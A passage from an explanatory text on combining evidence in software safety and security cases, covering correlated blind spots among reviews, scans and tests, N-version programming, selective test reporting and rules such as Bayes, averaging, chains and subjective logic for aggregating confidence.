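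Of these participants, 485 expected the strongest evidence first and 238 did not. Some people in each group then saw a stick only an inch on the favourable side of the midpoint. Those who had expected the strongest evidence rated the contestant's conclusion 34.7 on average, where 50 was neutral, while the others averaged 50.1. The first group's inference is sound if their expectation was right. For example, if a six-inch stick is the longest of the five, the other four probably average about 3.5 inches, and all five about 4. Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the task.

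Fernbach and his colleagues had considered this explanation of their results. Their abstract, reprinted in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, reports that the second experiment ruled it out. Some commenters there disagreed, arguing that whoever makes a claim will usually offer the best evidence for it. One suggested that such a small tax credit might show that Congress had little interest in electric cars. The objection is fair for the question about cars but less convincing for the election, because nobody would expect a newspaper's endorsement in one Colorado district to be the best available evidence about the whole House. The judgments about the election therefore look like a real error, while the students who marked James down were reasoning well.

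A developer who supports module X with only the certificates is much like the mathematics teacher. Suppose the assessor believes that 90 per cent of such developers run the scanning tool and enclose the report if it is clean, and that they never enclose one with warnings. A clean module then comes without a report 10 per cent of the time. A defective module comes without one 73 per cent of the time, because the tool finds the defects in 70 per cent of the defective modules that developers scan. The missing report therefore has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.73, or about 0.14. Multiplied by 1.2 for the certificates, this lowers her confidence that the module is clean from 50 per cent to 14 per cent.

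If she knows that this developer has no scanning tool, the missing report has a ratio of 1 and her confidence stays at 55 per cent after the certificates. If she does not know whether the developer has one, she can ask for the scan. A clean report would bring her confidence to 80 per cent.

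## When the items share a weakness

The combined ratio of 20 for module X is correct only if a defect that escapes one search is no more likely than any other to escape the next, and many defects do not meet that condition. Suppose the image library multiplies an image's width by its height to decide how much memory to reserve. For an enormous image, the product is too big for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small number, so the library reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The reviewers assumed that images have sensible sizes, the scanning tool has no rule for this mistake, and the testers sent only ordinary photographs. The three clean reports are then no evidence that this defect is absent.

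### A blind spot common to every search

Suppose that 20 per cent of possible defects are of a kind that the review, the scan and the penetration test all miss. Each method's overall detection rate is still 60, 70 and 50 per cent respectively. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every defective module has exactly one defect. All these numbers are illustrative.

Out of 100 defective modules, 20 now have a defect that none of the three methods finds. The 60 defective modules that the reviewers find, the 70 that the tool finds and the 50 that the testers find must all be among the other 80. If the methods are independent within those 80, the reviewers miss the defect in 20 of them, the tool misses an eighth of those 20, which is 2.5, and the testers miss three eighths of the 2.5, which is about 1. So about 21 of the 100 defective modules pass all three searches, compared with 6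 if the searches were fully independent.

In general, if *s* is the share of defects that no method can find and *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the overall detection rates, then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = s + (1-s)\left(1-\frac{d_1}{1-s}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_2}{1-s}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_3}{1-s}\right)$$

For module X this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.375, or 0.209. The joint ratio of the three searches is 1 / 0.209, or 4.8, and the certificates raise the total to about 5.7. An assessor who started at even odds is now 85 per cent confident instead of 95, so her doubt has roughly tripled, from 5 per cent to 15. One who started at 10 per cent reaches 39 per cent instead of 69.

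More searches of the same kind hardly help. At least 20 of every 100 defective modules will pass every such search, however many the developer commissions, so the joint ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5. The three searches already bring it to 4.8. A second penetration test would double the odds if it were independent, but here it raises the ratio only to 4.9. An assessor who started at 10 per cent confidence could not get above about 36 per cent from clean reports of this kind.

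| Share of defects that no method can find | Chance that all three miss a defect | Joint ratio of the three searches | Ceiling on the joint ratio | Confidence with the certificates, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 16.7 | none | 95% |
| 5% | 9% | 10.7 | 20 | 93% |
| 10% | 13% | 7.7 | 10 | 90% |
| 20% | 21% | 4.8 | 5 | 85% |
| 30% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 80% |

In the last row, the tool finds every defect that any of the methods can find, so the review and the penetration test add nothing to the scan.

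A test aimed at the blind spot is far more useful, even if weak by itself. Suppose an engineer sends the module enormous images and other extreme inputs, and exposes half of the hidden defects but none of the others. The test's overall detection rate is only 10 per cent, so its ratio alone is 1.11, lower than that of the certificates. But when the developer adds it to the other three searches, only about 11 of 100 defective modules go undetected instead of 21, and the joint ratio almost doubles, to 9.1. Weinstock and Lipson's remark that weak items can be compelling together applies much better to this test than to a second penetration test.

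The separate detection rates don't show whether there is a blind spot, because they are the same in every row of the table. To find out, the developer would have to run all the methods on the same set of known defects and count how many all of them miss.

### Two legs for one claim

Safety engineers often support a claim with two argument legs, each a self-contained line of evidence and reasoning. If one leg rests on a false assumption, the other may still hold. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, call this approach a kind of "argument fault-tolerance" and note that the guidance recommending it does not indicate how much confidence a second leg adds.

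The legs can differ in several ways. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes arguments that combine a mathematical proof with statistical tests, and others that back up a complicated leg with a deliberately simple one. Sometimes the only difference is that two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. For the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, one leg was based on the quality of the development process and the other on direct examination of the finished system.

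Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate the benefit for two equally good legs. Each rests on an assumption, for example that the tests resemble real use, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the evidence still leaves a 10 per cent doubt about the claim. If it is false, they pessimistically treat the claim as false. One leg alone therefore leaves a doubt of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.

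With two legs, they treat the claim as false only if both assumptions are false, and otherwise leave the doubt at 10 per cent. If *r* is the probability that both assumptions are false, then

$$\text{doubt} = r + (1-r) \times 0.1$$

If the assumptions are independent, *r* is 0.01 and confidence rises from 81 to 89.1 per cent. If *r* is 0.05, it rises only to 85.5 per cent. If *r* is 0.1, the two assumptions are always false together, and confidence stays at 81 per cent.

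The formula may understate the benefit, because it gives two sound legs no more weight than one. At the other extreme, if two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence would reach 97.2 per cent with independent assumptions, but Bloomfield and Littlewood consider that perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

They also doubt that the assumptions would be independent. An engineer who discovers that her tests did not resemble real use understands the system less well than she thought, so she should also worry about the specification she used for the proof. Even a worldwide community of independent experts can share an error. Research that Bloomfield and Littlewood cite found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

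A developer can try to choose a second leg that is strong where the first is weak, so that the two assumptions are both false less often than they would be by chance. This probably requires more evidence, because a leg with fewer assumptions has to establish more.

### When the oracle and the specification are both wrong

In 2007, Littlewood and Wright built a more detailed model of two legs supporting the claim that a program fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. In one leg, the program passes 4,602 tests, as judged by an oracle. The other leg is a proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification gives the wrong temperature for shutting down a reactor, the engineer who builds the oracle may copy the error. The program can then pass every test and provably meet its specification, yet still shut down the reactor at the wrong temperature.

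The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on others. It includes the program's true failure rate, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, and the results of the proof and the tests. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds and that a wrong oracle accepts every output.

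The table shows two of their examples, which also differ in some other settings.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the specification is wrong | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the oracle is wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability that both are wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same, if the two errors were unrelated | 0.175 | 0.04 |
| Doubt after the proof alone | 0.12 | 0.12 |
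| Doubt after the tests alone | 0.12 | 0.074 |
| Doubt after both | 0.045 | 0.062 |

In the first example, the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.12 would give a doubt of 0.014, less than a third of the correct figure. Multiplying doubts is wrong even for independent legs, because it counts the assessor's initial confidence twice. The settings imply that she started at about 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, and that either leg alone multiplies those odds by about 1.8, to a little over 7 to 1. Two independent legs that each had this effect would raise the odds to about 13 to 1, a doubt of about 0.07.

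The result of 0.045 is better than that because the two errors coincide less often than they would by chance. Littlewood and Wright describe the association between the errors as positive, but the printed probabilities that produce 0.045 make it negative. A positive association of the same size would give a doubt of about 0.09. The example therefore shows what a well-chosen second leg can achieve, and a developer whose oracle comes from the specification should expect less.

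The second example is closer to that situation. The errors coincide two and a half times as often as they would by chance, and adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062. If the errors were unrelated, adding the proof would reduce the doubt from about 0.066 to 0.032 by the same formula.

In another of their examples, a proof against a correct specification is infallible, and the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The doubt left after both legs depends almost entirely on how often the oracle is wrong when the specification is wrong. The doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right in that case, and 0.098, more than 400 times as large, if it is always wrong.

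### How good news can lower confidence

In the same model, a successful proof can make an assessor less confident than she was after the tests. She starts out 80 per cent confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 passed tests alone would raise it to 99.96 per cent. After both, she is only 96.7 per cent confident. Her reasoning goes as follows:

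1. After the tests, she thinks the specification is almost certainly correct, with only a 0.04 per cent chance that it is wrong.
2. She expects even a good program to contain some small fault, and thinks only about one program in a hundred is perfect. A proof against a correct specification would therefore probably fail.
3. A proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, by assumption. So when the proof succeeds, this is roughly a hundred times as probable if the specification is wrong as if it is correct.
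4. Her probability that the specification is wrong rises to 3.7 per cent.
5. She believes that a wrong specification nearly always goes with a wrong oracle, and a wrong oracle would have passed all 10,006 tests whatever the program did. In the cases she now worries about, the tests are worthless.

Each step is sound, given her beliefs. But Littlewood and Wright searched for these numbers, as they did for the example of the 17,921 passed tests, and make no claim about real experts in either case. They admit that some of the values look unlikely as real beliefs, such as her initial near certainty that the specification is correct. The pessimistic assumption in step 3 may also contribute. They found no case of the reverse, in which passed tests lower confidence after a successful proof even though each leg supports the claim by itself.

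Engineers often use a simpler version of this reasoning. If a scanning tool normally gives dozens of false warnings on code of this size and now gives none, an engineer should check that it ran.

### Programs written independently

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The calculated benefit assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

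Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program failed 2,297 times and another, from the other university, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

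Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Nothing in the specification suggested either mistake. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

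Differences in difficulty are enough to make searches overlap, even without a complete blind spot. Suppose half of all defects are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each finds 50 per cent overall. The probability that both miss a defect is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if their misses were independent. The joint ratio of two clean reviews is therefore 2.4 instead of 4. Enough reviewers would eventually find the hard defects, so the joint ratio has no ceiling, but ten reviewers would still miss 17 per cent of all defects.

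Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small problem and may not extend to others. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. The experiment shows that independence can fail badly, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the correlation of faults between versions was still debated.

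The result also affects testing. Some engineers had proposed running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output whenever they agreed, which would save the work of building an oracle. If both versions made the same mistake, the test would pass. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, there is probably even less reason to expect independent mistakes than with the 27 students.

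### How far searches for vulnerabilities overlap

Searches that work in different ways may overlap much less. In 2011, Austin and Williams applied four techniques to two medical records systems: testing from a written plan of attacks, free exploration by testers, an automated tool that attacked the running program, and another tool that analysed the source code. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

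| Technique | Vulnerabilities found in OpenMRS | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 |
| Automated attacks | 23 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities were found by more than one technique, and only one, an error page that revealed details of the system, was found by all four. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more serious injection flaws, while static analysis was best at finding insecure configurations. More than half of the vulnerabilities that static analysis found were of low severity.

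These results support using several techniques, but they don't show that the techniques are independent. Exploratory testing found just one of the 823 vulnerabilities that static analysis found. If exploratory testing had been equally likely to find any vulnerability in the system, this would suggest that it found about one in 823 of the total, so its 185 finds would imply more than 150,000 vulnerabilities. It is much more likely that the two techniques detect different kinds of vulnerability.

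The small overlap among the vulnerabilities found is encouraging, because it means each technique finds some that the others miss. However, the count leaves out any vulnerability that all four missed. Nobody knows how many of those OpenMRS had, and the table would look the same if there were many. The study also covers only one system, and with 62 student testers it had far more people available for exploratory testing than most developers would.

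The earlier study contains a good example of a weak null result. According to Elder and colleagues, one person explored the Tolven system for 15 hours and found no vulnerabilities, while the automated attacks found 22. They suspect that the earlier researchers counted some vulnerabilities more than once, so 22 may be too high, but Tolven certainly had some.

### Reporting only the tests that passed

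A developer can also create a common weakness by choosing which results to show. Suppose he sends one version of module X to several testing companies and gives the assessor a single clean report. Each test has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a defective module, never raises a false alarm and is independent of the others. The table shows how often a defective module would still give him a clean report to show.

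| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a defective module gets at least one clean report | True ratio of the single report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1.03 |

The report is worded the same in every row. With five tests, the report is almost worthless as evidence, because the developer was nearly certain to have a clean one to show. If he had disclosed all five results and all had been clean, their joint ratio would have been 32.

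Several clean reports can be even more misleading. If the developer shows three, an assessor who thinks these are the only tests calculates a ratio of 8. But if the developer ran five tests and the other two found defects in the same version, the module is certainly defective.

Choosing which reports to include can weaken the whole file. Suppose the developer arranges three reviews by different people, three scans with different settings and three penetration tests, but includes only one clean report of each kind. If all nine searches are independent, the total ratio, including the certificates, falls from 20 to 2.7, and confidence falls from 95 to 73 per cent, even if the reviewers, the tool and the testers all did excellent work.

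None of this requires dishonesty. The testers left the two crashes out of their report on module X only because of their contract. A developer may repair a defect after a failed test and reasonably send only the report on the repaired version. The failed test is still useful to the assessor, because a team that has made one such mistake may have made others.

The best protection is to agree on the list of tests before anyone runs them. The developer can number the planned tests and report what happened to each, including any he cancelled. If a result is missing, the assessor can ask for it. The testing company can also send its report directly to her.

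### Searching for common causes

Knight and Leveson explain that engineers who build critical hardware duplicate parts, but also look for single causes that could disable several parts at once. The engineers then change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a system that had been tripled for safety. They suggest that software may need similar techniques.

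An assessor can apply the same idea to evidence. The table shows invented examples of common causes she might find for module X.

| Common cause | Items affected | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same team or training | Certificates, code review | The reviewers took the same course as the programmers. If it omitted oversized numbers, the programmers would make that mistake and the reviewers would not look for it. |
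| Same tool | Static analysis, code review | The reviewers started from the tool's warnings, so they spent less time on code without any. |
| Same specification | Code review, penetration test | The specification does not say how to handle enormous images, so neither group considered them. |
| Same threat model (the list of attackers and attacks to defend against) | Code review, penetration test | The list leaves out attackers who already have an account. |
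| Same source | All four | The developer chose which reports to enclose. |

The search can follow these steps:

1. For each item, write down how it could have looked favourable even if the claim were false. For a clean scan, the tool might have had no rule for the defect, or somebody might have switched the rule off.
2. Compare the answers and mark any cause that appears under more than one item. Ask about the team, the tool, the specification, the threat model and the source each time, because similar job titles or separate documents can hide a common origin.
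3. For each pair of items, ask whether discovering that one was wrong would reduce confidence in the other. If it would, do not multiply their ratios as if they were independent.
4. Test the most serious overlaps. The developer can plant defects of the suspected kind, run every method on them and count how many escape all of them. Real vulnerabilities are useful too. In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, a follow-up to Austin and Williams's study, the researchers checked by hand whether more than one technique could have found each vulnerability.
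5. Remove the common cause where this is cheap, for instance by asking the reviewers to finish before they see the tool's warnings. Where it is not, add a test aimed at what the existing items would miss.
6. Record any remaining overlap in the security case, next to the side-claim that the items are independent, so that a later reader does not multiply their ratios.

A search for common causes can find only those that somebody thinks of, and the assessor may have the same blind spots as the developer. It therefore helps to involve someone who has not worked on the product and did not write the threat model. Even then, there may be no way to estimate how many defects a common cause hides. If so, the assessor can calculate how much difference the best and worst possibilities would make.

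## Putting a number on the whole case

An assessor who has a confidence for each of the smallest claims in a case can work upwards to a confidence for the top claim, but at each step she needs a rule for combining several confidences into one. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidences at every step, because an argument is sound only if all its subclaims are true. For a large case, this always gave a very low result, and it took almost no account of how the argument worked. In December 2025 they proposed choosing the rule according to how the subclaims support the claim above them.

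The choice makes a large difference. The table uses their own example of three subclaims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

| What the subclaims do | Rule | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| One removes every doubt that the others remove | Take the largest confidence | 90% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem (here 50, 30 and 20 per cent of it) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
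| Each is a link in a chain, and the second and third are likelier (89 and 95 per cent) once the earlier links hold | Multiply the confidences | 76.1% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Add the doubts and subtract them from 1 | at least 55% |

### Several grounds for one claim

Suppose testing alone would make an assessor 95 per cent confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis alone would make her 90 per cent confident. Her doubts are then 5 and 10 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply these doubts to get 0.5 per cent, which makes her combined confidence 99.5 per cent.

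Independence is a side-claim, and they multiply the result by the confidence in it. If that is 90 per cent, the total is 89.5 per cent. They conclude that a second, different method adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5 per cent is less than the 95 per cent she had from testing alone, so the rule gives too low a figure here. If the two methods overlapped completely, she would still have the 95 per cent from testing. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent. Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim is right when neither item would support the claim without it, for example if the side-claim is that both methods examined the version on sale.

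Nested support is the opposite extreme. If the developer of module X runs the scanning tool with all its rules and then again with half of them, the second clean report removes none of the doubt left by the first. The assessor should use only the larger confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this rule except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence.

There is also an optimistic limit, which applies if the items have no doubts in common. For two items with confidences *c*₁ and *c*₂, the combined confidence must satisfy

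$$\max(c_1, c_2) \;\le\; \text{confidence} \;\le\; \min(1,\; c_1 + c_2)$$

Two items at 49 per cent can therefore give anything from 49 to 98 per cent, and assuming they are independent gives 74. The range is much narrower for strong items, and 95 and 90 per cent give between 95 and 100. However, the doubt at the low end of that range is 5 per cent, ten times the 0.5 per cent that assuming independence gives, and this difference may matter to a buyer of critical software.

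An assessor can apply the same limits to the three searches of module X. At worst, the other two find nothing that the scan misses, so 30 of every 100 defective modules go undetected, and at best the three together miss none. If she starts at even odds that the module is defective, three clean reports raise her confidence that it is sound to between 77 and 100 per cent. Her confidence would be 94 per cent if the searches are independent, and 83 per cent with the blind spot that hides 20 per cent of defects.

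### Separate parts, and claims that must all hold

For an argument that divides a problem into parts, Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two hazards. The parts are the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both at once. An assessor thinks that these account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and is 90, 95 and 80 per cent confident that the system deals with them. The weighted average is

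$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.905$$

Multiplying by 99 per cent, her confidence in the side-claim that the parts are complete and do not overlap, gives 89.6 per cent.

A weighted average is correct if only one of the parts will matter on a given occasion. If the weights are the chances that the next dangerous situation will be each hazard alone, with 60 per cent for the first, then 90.5 per cent is the probability that the system copes with that situation. The probability that it can cope with all three hazards is at most 80 per cent, because a claim that needs three things to be true is never more probable than the least probable of them.

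The top claim about module X is of this second kind, since all three of its subclaims must be true. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident in the subclaim about the team's own code, 80 per cent in the one about the image library and 95 per cent in the one about the calls between them. If the subclaims are independent, her confidence in the top claim should be 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent, which is well below their average of 88 per cent. If she doesn't know how they depend on each other, she can add her doubts of 10, 20 and 5 per cent and subtract the total from 100 to get a lower limit of 65 per cent. The upper limit is 80 per cent, her confidence in the weakest subclaim.

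Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the average when an argument is divided by hazard, operating condition or component. The average suits operating conditions well because a system is in only one condition at a time. Whether it suits components depends on how the claim is worded. For example, a claim that no component has a vulnerability needs the stricter rule.

### Chains

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine part of a safety case for a highly capable AI system that criminals might misuse. The claim is that if somebody uses the system for a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. Three things have to happen:

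1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of the case's top claim becoming false.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues suppose that the evidence supports these three claims with probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Doubts about side-claims reduce the figures to 48, 81 and 56 per cent, and their product is 21.8 per cent. The remaining doubts of 52, 19 and 44 per cent add up to 115 per cent, so the cautious rule for unknown dependence gives a lower limit of zero.

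Multiplication usually requires independence, and these links are plainly not independent, because nobody can respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the product is exact all the same if each figure already assumes that the earlier links held:

$$P(1, 2, 3) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2)$$

The wording of the later links suggests this reading, since the five days run from the detection.

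A long chain of argument needs very high confidence in every link. Ten links at 95 per cent give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and each would need about 99.5 per cent for the whole chain to reach 95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues count seven separate judgements in their small fragment, including the side-claims, and find that each would need 99.3 per cent for the fragment to reach 95 per cent. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events, and the fragment is only part of a much larger case. A developer may do better by adding a second, different way to achieve the same result, such as an automatic shutdown, than by trying to perfect every link.

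Some steps fit none of these rules because their subclaims affect one another in several ways. For these steps, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, the kind of model that Littlewood and Wright used for two argument legs. In an invented example, an incorrect program has a 33 per cent chance of passing its tests, mainly because the oracle is poor. The chance falls to 13 per cent if testing starts only after a check that the specification is clear enough to derive tests from. No tool can derive such a network from an argument's diagram, because the diagram does not record how the subclaims depend on each other.

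### Multiplied doubts and Bayes' rule

Multiplying doubts resembles the earlier calculation for module X, but the two can give very different answers. The three searches miss 40, 30 and 50 per cent of defective modules. Multiplying these rates gives 6 per cent, and so 94 per cent confidence that the module has no defect. Bayes' rule also gives 94 per cent if the prior probability of no defect is 50 per cent, but only 65 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

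The 94 per cent from multiplication is the share of defective modules that the searches expose, and it does not depend on how common defective modules are. Bayes' rule gives the share of clean modules among those that pass all three searches. With 100 clean modules and 100 defective ones, 106 pass and 100 of those are clean, or about 94 per cent. With 100 clean and 900 defective, 154 pass and the clean share falls to about 65 per cent. The two methods agree in the first case only because 6 in 106 is close to 6 in 100.

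Bloomfield and Rushby describe confidence as the share of possible concerns that an item of evidence removes, which is close to a detection rate. However, they don't tell assessors to use detection rates. They estimate confidence as the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. Multiplying the doubts left by several such estimates counts the assessor's initial belief in the claim more than once, as in the example of the two argument legs.

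| Calculation for the three searches | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 94% | 65% |
| Multiply the chances of missing a defect | 94% | 94% |
| Multiply the doubts that remain after each search alone | 98% | 53% |

The error is easiest to see with worthless evidence. If three reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1, an assessor who starts at 50 per cent confidence stays there after reading any one of them. Multiplying the three 50 per cent doubts gives 12.5 per cent, which would raise her confidence to 87.5 per cent although none of the reports supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would use Good's measure to reject worthless items beforehand, but the same distortion affects weak items that pass this check.

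The distortion is small when the items are strong and the prior is near 50 per cent. In the unreachable-code example, Bayes' rule gives 99.4 per cent from even odds, where the multiplication gives 99.5. If the assessor had been 80 per cent confident before seeing either item, Bayes' rule would give 97.7 per cent, and her doubt would be more than four times the figure from the multiplication. Bayes' rule is therefore the better choice where several items support one claim and the assessor can estimate likelihood ratios. The other rules are still needed higher up, where different subclaims support a larger one.

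### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

An assessor might report 50 per cent confidence because she has examined many similar libraries and found defects in half of them, or because she knows nothing about libraries and has no reason to prefer either answer. Further evidence should change her mind more easily in the second case, but a reader can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

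Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, illustrate it with a person who cannot see an indicator light clearly. He assigns 0.2 to the light being on, 0.5 to its being off and 0.3 to "on or off", meaning he cannot tell. His belief that the light is on is therefore 0.2, and the plausibility that it is on is 0.5, which is 1 minus his belief that it is off. The difference, 0.3, is his ignorance. The assessor with experience of libraries would assign 0.5 to "clean" and 0.5 to "defective", while the one without any would assign 1 to "clean or defective".

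Subjective logic is a related method that expresses an opinion as three numbers adding up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and colleagues show how to derive them from counts. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones,

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give (0.8, 0, 0.2). With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1), which is complete ignorance.

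The method combines opinions, a step called fusion, differently for independent and dependent sources. If two independent sources each have eight favourable observations, cumulative fusion adds them to get sixteen, and the uncertainty drops from 0.2 to 0.11. If the sources may have seen the same eight observations, averaging fusion leaves the opinion at (0.8, 0, 0.2).

In an example from May 2026, Herd and colleagues have two subclaims that should each support the claim that a system's developers have dealt with a hazard. The opinion on the first is (0.86, 0, 0.14). Nobody has produced any evidence for the second, so the opinion on it is (0, 0, 1). The calculation has two stages:

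1. Fusing the two opinions leaves (0.86, 0, 0.14), because a source that knows nothing changes nothing.
2. The step from the subclaims to the claim has its own warrant, to which Herd and colleagues give a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Multiplying 0.86 by 0.95 gives a belief of 0.82. The rest becomes uncertainty, so the final opinion is (0.82, 0, 0.18).

If the assessor had assigned 50 per cent to the subclaim with no evidence and multiplied the doubts of 14 and 50 per cent, that subclaim would have raised her confidence to 93 per cent. Subjective logic avoids this mistake. The developer can also see from the result that nothing counts against the claim and that more evidence would help. An opinion of (0.82, 0.18, 0) would instead mean that some of the evidence was unfavourable.

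To make a decision, the assessor usually has to turn the opinion back into a probability. She multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate, which plays much the same part as a prior, and adds the result to the belief. The opinion (0.82, 0, 0.18) becomes 91 per cent with a base rate of 50 per cent, and 84 per cent with a base rate of 10 per cent. The base rate still affects the result, but less than a prior does in Bayes' rule.

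Herd and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative fusion assumes independence, which real evidence often lacks. They also acknowledge that somebody must supply two further opinions for every link in the argument, one on how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true and one on how credible it is if the premise is false. Bloomfield and Rushby object to this whole family of methods. They note that researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory and have not settled on one. They would also rather judge separately whether an argument is logical, whether it survives criticism and how strong it is, and they think these methods try to judge all three at once.

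### Twenty-one hazards

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of calculating confidence. They reproduced the published examples where they could, changed them slightly and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was not suited to variation.

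One method, by Ayoub and colleagues, uses Dempster-Shafer theory. The assessor scores how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is, and leaves the rest as uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway extended the original example to 21 hazards, with the top claim that the developer has eliminated or adequately reduced all of them. The evidence for each of the first 20 hazards was a formal verification with a sufficiency of 0.8. The method gave the top claim a sufficiency of 0.801.

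They then supposed that one of the 20 verifications had gone badly, with a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.9. The top claim fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. The result behaves like an average, in which a drop of 0.75 in one of 21 scores takes off only 0.036. But the claim covers all the hazards, so if one is very probably still there, the claim is very probably false.

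Next, they combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. The sufficiency of the top claim dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, and the method now rejected the argument. A developer could therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance by dividing one hazard into many.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach this calculation. It first requires the assessor to judge every subclaim true and the argument logically sound. Nobody could judge a subclaim true if it scored 0.05, so the assessor would send the case back. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it contrived to change the number of hazards, because a problem usually divides naturally into parts, and splitting the evidence into ten pieces would reduce confidence in each piece.

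The first reply deals with the example of the failed verification, but not with the averaging that caused the problem. Suppose a case has 20 hazards and the assessor is 95 per cent confident in the subclaim about each. She could reasonably judge every subclaim true, and her average confidence is 95 per cent, but if the subclaims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is only 36 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the product and the sum of doubts as a supplementary warning. For a claim that everything is in order, that warning should take precedence over the average.

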